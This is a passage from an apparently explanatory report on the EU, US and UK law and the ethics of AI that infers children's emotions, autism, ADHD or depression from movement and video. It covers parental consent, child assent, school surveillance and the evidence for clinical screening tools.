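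If weak science were the only reason for the ban, a company whose system correctly identified pupils' feelings 95% of the time could argue that the ban had lost its purpose. Kupiec reports that some commentators criticise the legislators for leaving room for this argument, but answers that the main reason is unequal power, which greater accuracy would not remove. Accurate software may even leave pupils worse off, because they could not hide boredom or distress from the school.

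The structure of the Act supports Kupiec. Emotion recognition is no more scientific in a shop than in a classroom, yet only the classroom use is banned. Article 5(1)(f) also has no accuracy threshold, so a better system would remain illegal until legislators changed the law. But unequal power does not fully explain the ban, because the Article permits software that infers a pupil's feelings from an essay, even though the pupil is just as dependent on the school.

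Accuracy could still matter under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose. Kupiec argues that emotion scores will struggle to meet this standard even under the medical and safety exceptions, because nobody can verify an inner feeling. This argument is most convincing when a school records "bored" as a fact about a pupil. A record of only the software's estimate and how often such estimates are wrong would be easier to defend.

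### The gap for autism and ADHD

Autism and ADHD are developmental conditions, not emotions. A school tool that inferred either from movement could therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(f), even though pupils would be no more able to refuse it than an emotion recognition tool, and the label could last much longer than a report of boredom. One argument for the distinction is that a diagnosis can bring a child support, while an emotion score rarely does. This is a good reason to permit clinical assessment, but a weaker one for letting a school use cameras to label children.

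Whether the ban applies could depend on how a system reaches its label. Rasool and colleagues first assigned emotion categories to children's faces in home videos, then used those categories to predict autism. A school that used such a system would be inferring emotions, so the ban might apply. A system that predicted autism directly from joint positions would not raise the ban for that reason. The European Commission lists detecting autism among the medical uses of emotion recognition, which suggests that it had in mind systems that infer emotions first.

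Another part of Article 5 bans systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion, political views or sexual orientation. Health is not one of the traits it lists. Instead, inferring health from biometric data counts as high-risk "biometric categorisation". The European Commission's 2026 draft gives the example of a system that uses patients' gait to sort them into early or advanced stages of a disease. By the same logic, sorting children into "autistic" and "not autistic" by their movement would be high-risk.

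A school tool may also be high-risk because it affects a child's education. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses what level of education a person should receive. The Commission's examples include a classifier that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs, using data such as test results, psychologists' reports and medical history. Software that only adapts lessons for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk if it doesn't determine their grades.

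High-risk systems remain legal, but their developers must manage risks, test accuracy, document how the system works and examine their training data for bias, and the people using the system must be able to override it. A developer cannot avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a teacher, because the Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as those that only prepare files for a human assessor. It does not exempt systems that profile people, which would include a tool that scores a child's behaviour for signs of autism.

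### Medical devices in the EU

A developer who claims that software helps to diagnose autism also brings it under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring a disease, or diagnosing a disability, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. Rule 11 generally places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, AI devices in those classes count as high-risk under the AI Act.

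A product's intended purpose depends on more than its label. In the part of the draft on regulated products, the European Commission notes that a provider also specifies this purpose in technical documents and in promotional or sales materials. A company could not safely call its product a movement game in the instructions while advertising it to parents as an autism test.

### Which rules apply now

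Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in May 2026, which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

| Date | What applies |
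|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions in schools and workplaces |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Whoever uses the system, such as a clinic or a shop, must inform people. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, this duty covers systems such as a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. Informing people does not make a banned use legal, and it is not the same as getting their consent.

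Until December 2027, a nursery could therefore use software that infers autism even if the supplier does not meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. But data protection law already applies, as do the medical-device rules if the supplier makes a diagnostic claim.

The last two dates may conflict for a device that infers a condition from gait, because it could be high-risk both as a medical device and as biometric categorisation. If both routes apply, the earlier date would probably apply to biometric categorisation. The German industry association Bitkom complains about this double coverage in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) and wants medical devices moved to a section of the Act that would reduce duplicate rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the May amendment did not make that change. The change could still happen, since a separate revision of the medical-device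 rules was in progress in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

### Medical claims in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(f). An American school can buy an emotion-recognition system unless a state law, a privacy law or its own policy prevents it. Federal product regulation applies mainly when a company makes a medical claim. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at labels and advertising to determine what the maker intends.

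Wellness products are regulated much more lightly. Congress has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating a disease, and the FDA does not enforce its device requirements against other low-risk wellness products. An app that helps people relax or sleep better would usually qualify as a wellness product. Under the FDA's 2019 guidance, a computer game that claims to diagnose or treat autism does not. An imitation game like CAMI would therefore be a medical device if its maker sold it as an autism test.

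The wellness exemption may let a company avoid FDA requirements by describing its app vaguely. A company that says its app "detects depression" must satisfy the FDA, but one that says its app "helps you understand your mood" may not have to, even if both apps use the same model to analyze the same walking data. The EU's medical-device rules have a similar weakness, but the second app would still count as emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act.

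The FDA has authorised two well-known devices that help clinicians diagnose autism, and neither uses pose estimation. For Canvas Dx, which the FDA authorised in 2021, a parent and a clinician each fill in a questionnaire, and trained analysts, not software, interpret the child's behaviour by answering questions about two short home videos. An algorithm then combines the answers and returns a positive result, a negative result or no result.

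EarliPoint, which the FDA cleared in 2022, measures where toddlers look. A child watches short films of children interacting while an eye tracker records the child's gaze from moment to moment, and software compares the gaze pattern with those of other children.

| | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the main trial | 425, aged 18 to 72 months | 475, aged 16 to 30 months |
| Reference standard | Specialist clinicians' diagnosis | Specialist clinicians' diagnosis |
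| Sensitivity | 98%, among children with a result | 71% |
| Specificity | 79%, among children with a result | 81% |
| Children given no result | 290 (68%) | Not part of the test's design |

The Canvas Dx figures come from the 14-site trial that Megerian and colleagues published in 2022. The device gave 78 positive results, of which 63 were correct, and 57 negative results, of which 56 were correct. Its results were usually correct, but it identified only about half of the autistic children, who made up about 29% of the 425 in the trial, or roughly 123. Of the autistic children it did not identify, one received a false negative and the others received no result.

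The company has since reported fewer missing results. In an analysis of the first 254 prescriptions, published in 2025, Canvas Dx returned a result for about 63% of children. These children came from ordinary practice, and more than half were autistic, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

EarliPoint's figures look less impressive but describe nearly every child who took part. Jones and colleagues, who published the trial in 2023, found that sensitivity rose to 78% and specificity to 85% among the 335 toddlers whose diagnosis the clinicians felt certain about. The overall figures are more relevant to a clinic, which also sees unclear cases.

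The main strengths of these trials were that they ran at several sites and compared each device with specialist diagnosis. They support using each device to help a clinician assess a child, but they are not evidence for screening a whole nursery, where autism is much rarer, or for inferring autism from gait.

The FDA has cleared QbTest, a test for ADHD that measures movement. A child performs a repetitive attention task at a computer while an infrared camera follows a marker on the child's headband. The test gives the clinician measures of activity, attention and impulsivity to consider alongside interviews and questionnaires. Because everyone performs the same task, the movement score is easier to interpret than fidgeting in a consulting room, though a clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

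### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no specific ban on emotion recognition in schools and relies mainly on data protection law. In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, warned organisations against using immature technologies that analyse emotions, including gait analysis. The deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said they "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The regulator also said it had yet to see an emotion-analysis system that satisfied data protection requirements. A school that ignored the warning would break the law only if its particular use of the data was unlawful.

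### Five hard cases

The table applies these rules to five products. The EU columns assume that a court would broadly follow the Commission's guidelines.

| Product | EU emotion ban | Other EU product rules | US federal product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom camera that reports pupils' engagement | Banned | Not relevant if banned | Not a medical device without a medical claim |
| Nursery tool that screens for autism by movement | Probably outside the ban | High-risk; also a medical device if it supports diagnosis | Medical device |
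| School corridor camera that detects depression from gait | Probably banned | A CE mark might help only for individual medical use | Medical device |
| Clinic game that helps diagnose autism by imitation | Outside the ban | Medical device and high-risk | Medical device |
| Parents' app that analyses home videos | Outside the ban if used privately | Depends on what it infers and claims | Depends on the claim |

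The classroom camera is the clearest case, because the Commission names inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use. The Commission has already rejected the defence that attention is not an emotion, although psychologists might accept it. Article 5(1)(f) would not prohibit a camera that only counted raised hands.

A nursery tool that infers children's health from biometric data would be high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027. It could also fall under the Act's education rules if the nursery used its score to decide where to place a child. A nursery that bought a general movement tracker and used it to pick out children who might be autistic could take on the legal duties of the tracker's provider, because the Act can transfer those duties to an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose.

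The Commission's depression example weighs against the supplier's best argument for the corridor camera, which is that depression is an illness and identifying illness is not emotion recognition. A camera that films every pupil would also have great difficulty meeting the strict necessity requirement. A walking test given by a school doctor to one pupil would be much easier to justify.

The ban does not apply to the clinic game because the game infers a condition in a healthcare setting. Its developer would need evidence for the exact claim it made. A trial comparing autistic children with neurotypical children would not support a claim that the device can distinguish autism from ADHD.

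The parents' app could fall into several legal categories without any change to its code. If its developer claims that it detects autism, it is a medical device in both the EU and the United States. If it reports that a child is sad or anxious, it is probably a high-risk emotion recognition system in the EU but may count as a wellness product in the United States. If it only counts how often the child jumps, it may fall outside both sets of rules. If a nursery required parents to use the version that reports emotions, the ban would apply.

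The AI Act's duty to inform applies to organisations and professionals who use a system, not to people who use one for personal, non-professional purposes. The company behind the app must still meet its own obligations, but the Act does not require a parent who films a child at home to tell the child that software is being used to infer how they feel.

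## Consent to psychological inference

Anyone who wants to infer a child's psychological condition from movement usually needs someone's agreement first. An adult who understands what will happen, is free to refuse, and agrees has given informed consent. A young child cannot do this, so researchers and doctors ask both a parent or guardian and the child. The parent or guardian gives parental permission, a legal agreement on the child's behalf that laws and forms often call parental consent. The child gives assent, which is agreement in terms the child understands. A child who refuses, in words or otherwise, dissents.

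*Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, covers research supported by the federal health department. It defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement, so failing to object does not count. An ethics board decides which children can assent, taking account of their age, maturity and psychological state. One parent's permission can be enough when the risk is minimal, but both parents must normally agree to riskier research that offers the child no direct benefit.

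In their research on the CAMI imitation game, Santra and colleagues obtained written consent from the parents and verbal assent from the children, aged 7 to 13, before collecting any data.

Dissent is harder to recognise in a toddler. A toddler who wants to stop watching a film may turn away from the tablet, and the SenseToKnow app would record the head turn as data about autism. A child who does not speak may have no other way to refuse, so an adult in the room has to watch for signs that the child wants to stop.

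### Agreeing to a film and agreeing to an inference

A parent who lets a school film sports day knows roughly what the film will show, but not what software could later infer from it. Stenum and colleagues studied hand flapping using recordings of toddlers made more than twenty years earlier. Whatever the parents agreed to then, they could not have had today's pose estimation in mind.

Inference can also take away parents' choice of whom to tell about a child's condition, because the software may suggest one they don't know about. A skeleton sequence that a parent approved for a study of running could also later go into classifiers for autism and depression.

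The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", as the campaign group Privacy International explained in *Consent in Schools* in December 2026. A parent's agreement to the filming of a sports lesson would not cover reusing the film to produce an autism score. Because that score is health data, an organisation that relies on consent needs explicit consent, such as a signed statement that names the purpose. A clinic may be able to rely on another legal ground instead, such as providing healthcare.

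When American regulators amended the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), they had to decide how far to protect information derived from movement. The rule covers operators of online services directed to children under 13, and operators who know they are collecting a child's data. They must notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from the child.

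In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission proposed adding "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" to the definition of personal information in its children's privacy rule. Companies objected that such data often cannot identify anyone, and the agency dropped the phrase. The final *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) instead lists "gait patterns" among the biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise a person. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

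The rule therefore names gait as a way to identify a child, not as a source of psychological information. It covers a gait pattern that could identify a child, even if the company never uses it to do so. An average arm swing stored with nothing that identifies the child probably falls outside the rule, but the original video is covered because the rule already treated video containing a child's image as personal information.

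A consumer group asked the Federal Trade Commission to extend its rule to inferences about children, arguing that a company's assumptions could embarrass or stigmatise a child. The Commission accepted that inferences can be sensitive, but concluded that the statute covers only information collected from a child, so it cannot cover inferences drawn from other sources. The Commission did not explain how the rule treats an autism label that a company infers from video the child supplied.

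### The argument that a parent's consent is enough

Someone who thinks that a parent's consent should settle the matter could argue as follows:

1. The parent understands what will be inferred.
2. The parent can refuse without cost.
3. The parent's agreement protects the child's interests.
4. The parent can withdraw the agreement with effect.

Therefore a parent's consent is enough to permit psychological inference about the child.

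Each premise of the argument is true only in some circumstances. The argument is still appealing, because parents already consent to their children's operations, blood tests and psychological assessments, and few people would rather leave those decisions to a school or a software company.

### What a parent would have to understand

Under American special-education law, consent requires that a parent receive all the relevant information in their own language and agree in writing, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.9 Consent*. The consent must also describe the activity and list any records that the school will release, and to whom.

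Information relevant to consent would include how often a movement test is wrong. A parent who signs a nursery's screening form after hearing only that its autism test is "80% accurate" does not know that most of the children it flags would probably not be autistic.

Parents do not need to know how a neural network works to consent to a movement test, just as they do not need to understand the chemistry of a blood test. But a doctor can usually tell them what a blood test measures and how reliable it is for patients like their child. Most developers of movement tests cannot do this, because they have not tested their systems on an independent group of children. Parents could still give informed consent if the developer told them that the error rate for children like theirs is unknown, but they would be consenting to an experiment rather than an established test.

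Consent to future uses is more difficult because nobody can describe an inference that researchers have not yet thought of. Medical researchers often ask for broad consent to later studies of stored samples. The same approach is reasonable for movement data if the later study reports only group results, but it is much harder to justify if someone could attach a new label to a particular child.

### The cost of refusing

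A family can usually turn down a test at a private clinic and go elsewhere, but refusing one at school is harder. Privacy International points out that most children can attend only a few schools, which often come under the same authority and use the same technology. Other schools may charge fees, be too far away or lack suitable provision for a disabled child. Home schooling takes time, money and skill, and parents who simply keep a child at home can face prosecution. The problem is probably worst for the families that autism and ADHD software is meant to help, because a child who needs extra support has fewer schools to choose from.

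A Swedish case shows that consent at school can be invalid even when families have an alternative. In a three-week trial, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils as they entered the classroom. The school board said that recording attendance by hand took ten minutes a lesson, and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year. Guardians gave explicit consent. Pupils could decline or withdraw at any time, and teachers would then record their attendance in the usual way.

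Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, nevertheless fined the board 200,000 kronor. It reasoned in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019) that the consent was not freely given because pupils depend on the school for their grades, student funding and future prospects. It added that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the decision in 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

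The regulator did not rule out all consent at school. It cited a government inquiry's view that consent could be suitable for school photographs, and distinguished these from attendance checks, which are compulsory and matter a great deal to the pupil. The decision can still look overprotective, because it rests on the pupils' general dependence and not on evidence that any family felt pressured.

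For the purposes of consent, a depression score is more like an attendance check than a school photograph, because teachers may act on it in ways the pupil cannot foresee. The case for accepting consent is stronger when the parents have asked for the assessment. The Swedish case concerned recognising pupils, not inferring their mental state, so it does not settle whether consent is valid in either situation.

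The Swedish project would have been unlawful even with valid consent, because Datainspektionen also found that facial recognition intruded on pupils' privacy more than taking attendance required. Under the GDPR, data use must be necessary for its purpose even when people have agreed to it. In the EU, therefore, a parent's consent would not always be enough even if all four premises were true.

Under an American special-education rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a school may not deny a family one service or activity because a parent refused another. This prevents a formal penalty for refusing, but a parent may still worry about seeming difficult to a teacher who will have their child all year.

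### When American schools must ask a parent

Two federal laws affect whether an American school needs a parent's consent to evaluate a child. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) governs special education. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) limits how schools can ask about sensitive subjects, including mental health.

Under the IDEA, a school must obtain a parent's informed consent before it first evaluates a child for a disability. For infants and toddlers, the responsible agency needs consent even to screen for a suspected disability, according to eCFR's *Parental consent and ability to decline services*.

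The rules for school-age children make it easier to justify using a camera without parental consent. The Center for Parent Information and Resources reproduces a provision that lets a school review existing data without parental consent, or give all children a test without it, unless every parent must consent to that test. A school might argue that a corridor camera is such a test, or that running new software on old footage is a review of existing data.

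The second argument looks weak. eCFR's *Evaluations and Reevaluations* lists earlier evaluations, classroom assessments and teachers' observations as examples of existing data. A newly calculated autism score is none of these, even if it comes from an old video.

The PPRA could apply where the IDEA does not. The US Code's *Protection of pupil rights* (2022) covers any "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals a pupil's mental or psychological problems. "Analysis" is broad enough to include software that infers depression from the way a pupil walks. Autism and ADHD are less certain to count as psychological problems.

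The Education Commission of the States' *Measuring Students' Mental Health While Protecting Their Privacy* explains that schools must generally notify parents about a survey and let them opt out, but need a parent's active agreement if the survey is federally funded and pupils have to take part. In a letter reported by the education news outlet K-12 Dive, Education Department official Frank Miller Jr. noted that pupils who are free to refuse may still feel they have to take part, because of peer pressure or to please a teacher. He concluded that schools need written consent for mental health screening and that an opt-out is not enough.

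A related federal regulation, reproduced by Montana State University, requires prior consent for psychological testing whose "primary purpose" is to reveal potentially embarrassing psychological problems. A supplier could try to avoid this requirement by selling a camera for school security with mood detection as an extra.

Some state laws would make this harder. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Legal Requirements for Parental Consent for School Based Surveys* (2025) describes an Indiana law covering any analysis that reveals a pupil's "attitudes, habits, traits, opinions, beliefs, or feelings". That wording closely fits emotion recognition from gait, whatever the camera's main purpose.

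| Federal rule | What it covers | The parent's role |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Personal information that online services collect from children under 13 | Must consent first |
| IDEA, infants and toddlers | Screening for a suspected disability, evaluation and services | Must consent first |
| IDEA, school age | First evaluation for special education | Must consent first |
| IDEA, school age | Reviews of existing data and tests given to all children | Usually no consent needed |
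| PPRA | Analyses that reveal psychological problems | Must consent to required, federally funded ones; can usually opt out of others |

COPPA's role in schools is unsettled. The Federal Trade Commission proposed writing into the rule an exception that would let schools authorise data collection in place of parents, but left it out of the final version to avoid conflict with planned changes to the rules on education records.

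### The parent's interests and the child's

Parents usually know their child better than a school or company does, and they live with the consequences of their decision, so there is good reason to give their agreement a great deal of weight. But their interests can differ from the child's. For example, a parent might want an autism score to use against the other parent in a custody dispute. Lyu (2026), writing for a youth rights organisation in *Your Child Is Not a Dataset*, objects to parents who supply their children's private moments as data for AI.

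American research rules allow for cases where a parent's permission does not protect the child. They require many children's own assent as well as a parent's permission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an ethics board can also waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the children, as in research on neglect or abuse, provided that the researchers protect them in another way.

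A parent's refusal can also harm a child. Parents who fear the stigma of a diagnosis may refuse an assessment for a child who is struggling at school, and the child may then go without help for years.

The IDEA takes this risk into account, but only for some children. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.300 (a)*, if a parent refuses a first evaluation of a child in public school, the school may seek mediation or a hearing, but does not have to, unless state law prevents it. For infants and toddlers, the agency must explain what the child would miss but cannot challenge the refusal at a hearing. The Arizona Department of Education explains that once special education has begun, a school must stop providing it if a parent withdraws consent in writing.

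Parents who decline an unproven movement test do their child little harm, because a doctor can still use questionnaires, observation and an interview, but refusing every assessment may do a great deal. This potential harm is a reason to let schools press for a full assessment in serious cases, but a poor reason to film a child's walk against the family's wishes.

Consent does not make a weak test adequate. eCFR's *Evaluations and Reevaluations* requires schools to use several kinds of evidence and to use each test only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable. Even if a parent agreed to a movement test, the school could not decide from the score alone that the child has a disability.

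### Withdrawing consent

Withdrawing consent can stop a school from making more recordings, but it may not undo what has already happened. Under the IDEA, withdrawal is not retroactive. If a parent withdraws consent for a child's special education services, the school does not have to remove references to those services from the child's records. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but doing so does not make earlier lawful use of their data unlawful.

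School records can also last much longer than a parent expects. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* reports that since 2002 England has kept named pupil records indefinitely in a national database. The records include whether a child has special educational needs. A movement score would not necessarily enter the database, but if it led a school to record a special need, that record could outlast the family's consent. Even if the school deleted the score, a teacher who had seen it might still treat the child differently.

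A defender of parental consent can point out that people also consent to operations, which nobody can undo. This shows that premise 4 is too strong, since consent can be valid without being fully reversible if the parent knows what will be permanent. But surgeons can usually give good evidence that an operation is worth its permanent effects, and the developers of movement tests do not yet have comparable evidence.

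### Old home videos

Suppose a father filmed his daughter's third birthday party in 2014. She is now 15, and he wants to upload the video to an app that looks for early signs of autism. Nobody agreed to a developmental test when he made the video.

COPPA would not help her, because she is over 13. It might not apply to a younger child either, because the father, not the child, would be supplying the video. In the EU, the company would need a legal ground for creating health data about the daughter. If it analysed the movements of any other children at the party, it would need a legal ground for their data too, and their parents may not know the video exists.

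Old videos can be useful in an autism assessment, because a diagnosis requires signs from early development and a recording may be more reliable than a parent's memory twelve years later. If the daughter wants an assessment, she could ask a clinician to watch the video as one part of it. Even though her father permitted the filming when she was three, the choice should be mainly hers, because she is now old enough to understand the question and will live with the answer.

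### One family refuses a playground camera

If a school uses a playground camera to look for signs of autism in a class of 30, and all but one family agrees, the boy whose family refused cannot use the playground without being filmed. The Swedish pupils, by contrast, could have gone back to the ordinary attendance register.

The school could keep him indoors, but he would then lose his break because his parents had refused. It could give him a coloured vest so that the software could exclude him, but every other child would see that he was different. Software could delete his skeleton sequence automatically, but it would first have to pick him out from the other children. If it did so by his face or gait, the school would be processing his biometric data to respect his family's refusal to be analysed.

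The school could arrange separate sessions for children who want to take part, so one household's refusal of the playground camera would not deny other children a test their families might find useful. These sessions would probably produce better evidence than the camera, since every child could do the same task.

American research rules might treat the camera more leniently, because the Code of Federal Regulations can exempt research that observes children's public behaviour if the researchers do not take part in it. However, a school playground is not clearly a public place, and a camera that scores each child for autism does much more than observe. In an EU school, the ban on emotion recognition would apply to software that inferred emotions, even if all 30 families agreed to its use.

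### A teenager refuses and a parent agrees

Ana, the 16-year-old who hid her disappointment after an exam, has seemed low for weeks. Her mother agrees to a test at school that checks for depression from the way Ana walks, but Ana refuses.

The legal weight of Ana's refusal depends on the technology and the country. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school in England or Wales may not use a biometric recognition system on a pupil who objects, even if the parents agree. The Act covers systems that recognise people, so it probably does not protect her from software that only infers depression. American special-education law requires the parent's consent but not the child's assent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026) lists children's evolving capacity among its principles, which suggests that a teenager's view should count for more than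 a small child's.

Ana's mother has a serious argument for going ahead, because depression can itself lead a teenager to refuse help. On a similar argument, research rules allow an ethics board to approve a study without a child's assent if the study offers an important health benefit available nowhere else.

A walking test does not meet that standard. A doctor can talk to Ana, use an established questionnaire and ask about her safety without filming her walk. Testing her against her will would also make the result less informative, since a teenager who resents being there may walk stiffly or slowly for that reason alone. If Ana seemed at risk of harming herself, adults would have good reason to act without her agreement, but they should arrange an urgent clinical assessment rather than a gait test.

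### A finding of depression that nobody asked for

A 15-year-old boy goes to a sports clinic with a sore knee. He and his parents agree to a video analysis of how he walks. The software also calculates a depression score, which the physiotherapist did not request, and the boy's score is high. Doctors call a result like this an incidental finding.

The family agreed to an examination of his knee, so the clinic cannot treat that as specific consent to a psychiatric inference. Yet withholding the score seems hard to defend if it might lead to help. The score's usefulness depends on its accuracy. If the software matched the results that Liu and colleagues reported for depressed and healthy adolescents, and 50 of every 1,000 patients had depression, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 120. Only about one in four flagged patients would have depression. That proportion would probably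 be lower at this clinic, because a sore knee also changes how people walk.

The physiotherapist should therefore not tell the boy or his parents that he has depression. It would be better to explain that the software produced an unreliable score that nobody had requested, ask the boy privately how he has been, and offer a referral if his answers are concerning. The clinic could avoid the problem with later patients by switching the score off or by asking them before the recording whether they want it.

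## Safeguards for use on children

A sports clinic can switch off an unwanted depression score, but this protects its patients only while the clinic chooses to keep it off. Laws and professional rules could protect children more reliably, but people disagree about how strict they should be. Some would ban the use of software to infer a child's psychological condition, except in research. Others would allow such software only as a regulated medical tool used by a clinician. A third group wants wider screening, including in schools, to reach children whom clinicians now miss.

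### Prohibition, clinical use or wider screening

*PI’s submission on the right to be safe in education*, from the campaign group Privacy International, comes closest to calling for a ban on inferring children's psychological conditions from movement. It asks for a ban on facial recognition and emotion recognition in education, citing security risks, inaccuracy and discriminatory bias. The request does not cover clinics or homes, or the detection of autism.

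A supporter of a full ban could add that children can rarely refuse, that a label can follow them for years, and that most developers have not tested their systems on an independent group. Research would remain legal, so developers could still collect the missing evidence. Inspectors could also enforce a ban more easily than a rule about how a school may use each score.

The case for clinical use is that a ban would also take a possible aid away from families who have asked for help. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, takes a similar position on autism tools in general. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026) explain in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children aged 0–5* that NICE accepts that a tool showing a raised likelihood of autism can support a decision, but says nobody should use it to confirm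 or rule out the diagnosis.

The developers of the imitation game CAMI want to give clinics, schools and families a faster diagnostic tool without replacing physicians, according to 6abc's *University of Pennsylvania researchers develop AI tool to help speed autism evaluations* (2026). One of them, Rene Vidal, expects the game to become "an automated component of the complete diagnosis". It is hard to see how a family using it at home would get the rest of that diagnosis.

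The best reason for wider screening is that the present system favours parents who know where to ask for help. *Clinical and Sociodemographic Characteristics Associated with Access to Early Intervention Programs* describes Italian families seeking help for infants with early signs of autism. Most parents had contacted the researchers without a paediatrician's referral, and those who did so tended to be better educated. The researchers suggest national screening within routine paediatric care, which would also reach the other families. They do not propose using movement software, but the same argument would support a cheap automated test.

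International guidance does not settle the dispute. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, lists ten requirements, such as protecting children's data, ensuring fairness and explaining how systems work. Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Catherine Russell, called on 1 December for stronger government oversight of AI. Supporters of all three positions could accept both the requirements and the call for oversight.

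The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child's 2021 guidance on the digital environment, General Comment No. 25, encourages governments to prohibit practices that interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gives "emotional analytics or inference" as an example. But the Committee also welcomes digital technology that improves the diagnosis of children's physical and mental health, so its position is closer to allowing clinical use than to a complete ban.

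### The benefits and harms of an early label

Two trials that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe support early identification. Autistic toddlers who received the Early Start Denver Model, a therapy programme, gained more in IQ and everyday skills than those referred to the usual services. In a later randomised trial, children who began a programme with their parents at 18 months gained more in language, social communication and daily living skills than those who began at 27 months. However, a recent meta-analysis found that very early programmes do not bring consistently large improvements by age three.

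Evidence that treatment works is also not enough to justify screening everyone. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening young children when nobody has raised a concern. Screening would find some children with milder signs than those in the treatment trials, and these children might benefit less. The trials were of toddlers, so they offer little support for testing children aged 7 to 13 with CAMI, although an older child may still need help at school.

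Supporters of screening can reply that a false alarm for autism often leads to another useful finding. Monteiro and colleagues followed children who had failed at least one autism screen. Of these children, 18% were later diagnosed with autism and 59% with a different neurodevelopmental condition. A referral is therefore not always wrong when the child turns out not to be autistic, although these children were identified by ordinary screening and a movement test might flag a different group.

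The harm from a wrong label is harder to estimate, because there is little direct evidence about children whom movement software has mislabelled. It probably depends largely on who sees the result. A clinician who sees a high score and then rules out autism can correct the record the same day. If a teacher sees the same score, they may go on expecting less of the child, and a later correction may never reach the next school.

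These considerations favour testing children someone is already concerned about, and telling as few people as possible. They weigh against screening a whole school more than against using a test in a clinic.

### Whether limits hold once cameras are in place

People who want prohibition also doubt that a school would keep to a narrow use once it had cameras. The available records mostly concern facial recognition, but they are relevant because pose estimation works on ordinary video, so a supplier could add movement analysis to some existing cameras by changing the software.

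Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026) gives examples from several countries. A planned attendance system in the Indian state of Karnataka is expected to cover more than 52,000 schools and links to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals. A Texas school district has put facial recognition at 32 entrances. In Serbia, investigators had to search procurement records to discover that school cameras were capable of facial recognition.

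A 2024 report by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to education describes an attendance system in more than 1,500 schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná. Teachers and experts reported many identification errors, particularly for dark-skinned students. The government does not appear to have studied the system's effect on human rights beforehand. The rapporteur cites an investigation whose headline, "Facial recognition in Paraná imposes emotion monitoring in schools", suggests that the system did more than take attendance. The rapporteur also reports that schools in Hong Kong use software that analyses pupils' facial expressions to judge their mood and motivation and to predict their marks.

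These examples show that the worry is realistic, but not how often schools expand a system's use, since a campaign group's map naturally collects troubling cases. Governments can also set and enforce limits. New York State has banned facial recognition in its schools, and Sweden's regulator fined the school board in Skellefteå over its attendance trial. Enforcement requires somebody outside the school who knows that the system exists and has the power to stop it, and in Serbia nobody outside the school knew.

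### A stated purpose and evidence for it

A stated purpose should name the children, the condition, the decision and the person who will make it. A purpose such as "to support pupil well-being" would allow almost any use. If the purpose is "to help clinicians at this hospital assess referred children aged 7 to 13 for autism", researchers know what to test and families can tell when someone has gone beyond the agreement.

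A tool's stated purpose does not protect children if advertising or daily practice departs from it. Kinfu and colleagues are cautious in their paper on CAMI, but Kaleab Kinfu told 6abc that they use the score "to see if that child is in the spectrum or not". A parent who heard only the interview could reasonably take the score for a diagnosis.

Testing a system prospectively in the population it is meant for guards against adopting one that works only in the laboratory. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that the M-CHAT, a parent questionnaire used to screen for autism, performed less well in routine care than early validation studies suggested. Among 36,233 toddlers in one health system, Carbone and colleagues found that it had a sensitivity of 33.1%, and only 17.8% of the children it flagged were autistic. But the autistic children it flagged were diagnosed at 38.5 months on average, compared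 with 48.5 months for other autistic children. The questionnaire may not account for the whole ten-month difference, because the flagged children may have had more obvious signs.

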